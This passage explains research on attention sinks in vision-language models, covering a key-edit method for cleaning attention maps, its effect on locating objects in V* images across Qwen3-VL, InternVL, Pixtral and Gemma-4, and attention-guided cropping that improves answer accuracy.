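| Raw attention | 0.642 | 0.352 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Key edit | 0.988 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Effective attention | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Both methods make the object patch the brightest part of the image. The key edit does this by changing the scores, so the softmax selects different tokens and the head's output can change. Effective attention changes only how the map displays the weights, so the output stays the same. It also removes the text sink, which the key edit strengthens.

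The example also shows why the freed weight goes back to the text sink. If one token's score falls, the softmax shares its weight among the others in proportion to what they already have, and here the text sink has almost all of the rest. The paper describes the attention as "borrowed" from the text sink. The return of the weight supports this description less strongly than the experiments on keys do, because weight lost by any image token in such a head would go mostly to the text sink.

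The two methods differ more on long inputs. Qwen3-VL turns a V* picture into about 3,300 image tokens. If the value vectors have 128 entries, as in Llama-2, a token keeps at most about 4% of its own weight on average in effective attention, and the rest spreads over tokens with similar values. The key edit does not spread an object's weight in this way. The paper did not compare the two methods.

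### Does the edited map find the object?

People drew the boxes in V* without using the model, so the boxes provide an independent test. They cover only 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens, so a random token would rarely fall inside one. The table covers the four models that have visual sinks and can attend to the whole text in every layer. "Brightest token on the object" is the share of pictures in which the image token with the most attention lies inside the box, averaged over the layers examined.

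| Model | Text sink's share of attention | Brightest token on the object | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |

On average, attention to the object did not increase. The object became the brightest part because the sinks no longer received more attention than it did. The answers matched those of the unedited model in 94% to 99% of cases, which fits the earlier finding that these sinks contribute little to the output.

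A simpler correction is to blank out every image token above the 100-fold threshold without changing the model. On a slightly different selection of layers and pictures, this put the brightest token on the object in 20% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 45% for the key edit. In models without strong sinks it did harm, because up to 86% of the tokens it blanked out lay on the object.

The edit failed in Gemma-4. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so the question's tokens cannot attend to the text sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. Unlike the other sinks, these image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output in the layers where they act as sinks. Editing their keys changed the answers without removing the stray bright patches from the attention map. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the edit lowered accuracy by 7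 percentage points on V* and by 13 to 14 on HR-Bench, a set of larger pictures, unless the researchers left the first quarter of the layers unedited.

They also tried moving the visual sinks' attention to other image tokens, as Kang and colleagues had done. In Qwen3-VL-8B this raised the attention on the object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve. This result and Kang and colleagues' can both be correct, because the tests differed. This one used other models, chose heads differently and moved only the weight on visual sinks, although the text sink often holds far more. If a head gives 0.6 to the text sink, 0.05 to visual sinks, 0.25 to the other image tokens and 0.1 to the remaining text, Kang and colleagues' method would raise the 0.25 to 0.64, while moving all the weight on the visual sinks would raise it only to 0.30.

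Image sinks may accompany worse answers about documents. In *DeCoRAG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-VL to extract facts from 500 figures and tables. The model tended to extract fewer facts when more of its attention went to the top left corner. Masking the pixels in that corner did not reduce the attention there, so the corner's content was not causing it. Having the model work from a general description of the page reduced attention to the corner and improved extraction. But the description also supplies information, so the improvement does not show that the sink caused the poor results.

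### Crops from the cleaned map

The last test in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* uses the map to help the model answer questions. While the model reasons, a program measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The first time this uncertainty passes a threshold, the program crops the region of the picture with the most attention, using one third of the picture's width and height, and adds the crop to the reasoning at full resolution. The key edit applies only to the separate calculation that produces the map, so the unedited model writes the answer.

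Across ten models and four benchmarks, the crops improved accuracy in 39 of 40 cases, by 4.3 percentage points on average. Much of this gain comes from cropping itself rather than from cleaning the map. In the 28 cases that tested crops from both maps, accuracy rose by 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw map. Gemma-4 is not in this comparison because its crops always came from the raw map. Averaging the published gains separately for models with and without strong visual sinks shows where the cleaning helps.

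| Models | Crop from the raw map | Crop from the cleaned map |
|---|---|---|
| four with strong visual sinks | +2.1 | +4.2 |
| three without | +4.0 | +3.9 |

This pattern is good evidence that the sinks had misdirected the crops. On V*, the crop for Qwen3-VL-8B contained the centre of the object in 22% of cases with the raw map and 90% with the cleaned one. For Pixtral-12B, the figure rose only from 13% to 38%, so removing the sink did not make its map reliable.

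The experiment does not show that adding the crop at the moment of uncertainty matters. In six of the ten models, the program added a crop to more than 90% of the questions on every benchmark, and the researchers did not test adding one every time or at a random point. Some of the gain may also come from giving the model a second image of any kind. For Qwen3-VL-8B, crops based on the raw map improved accuracy on V* by 2.1 points, although most of them missed the object.
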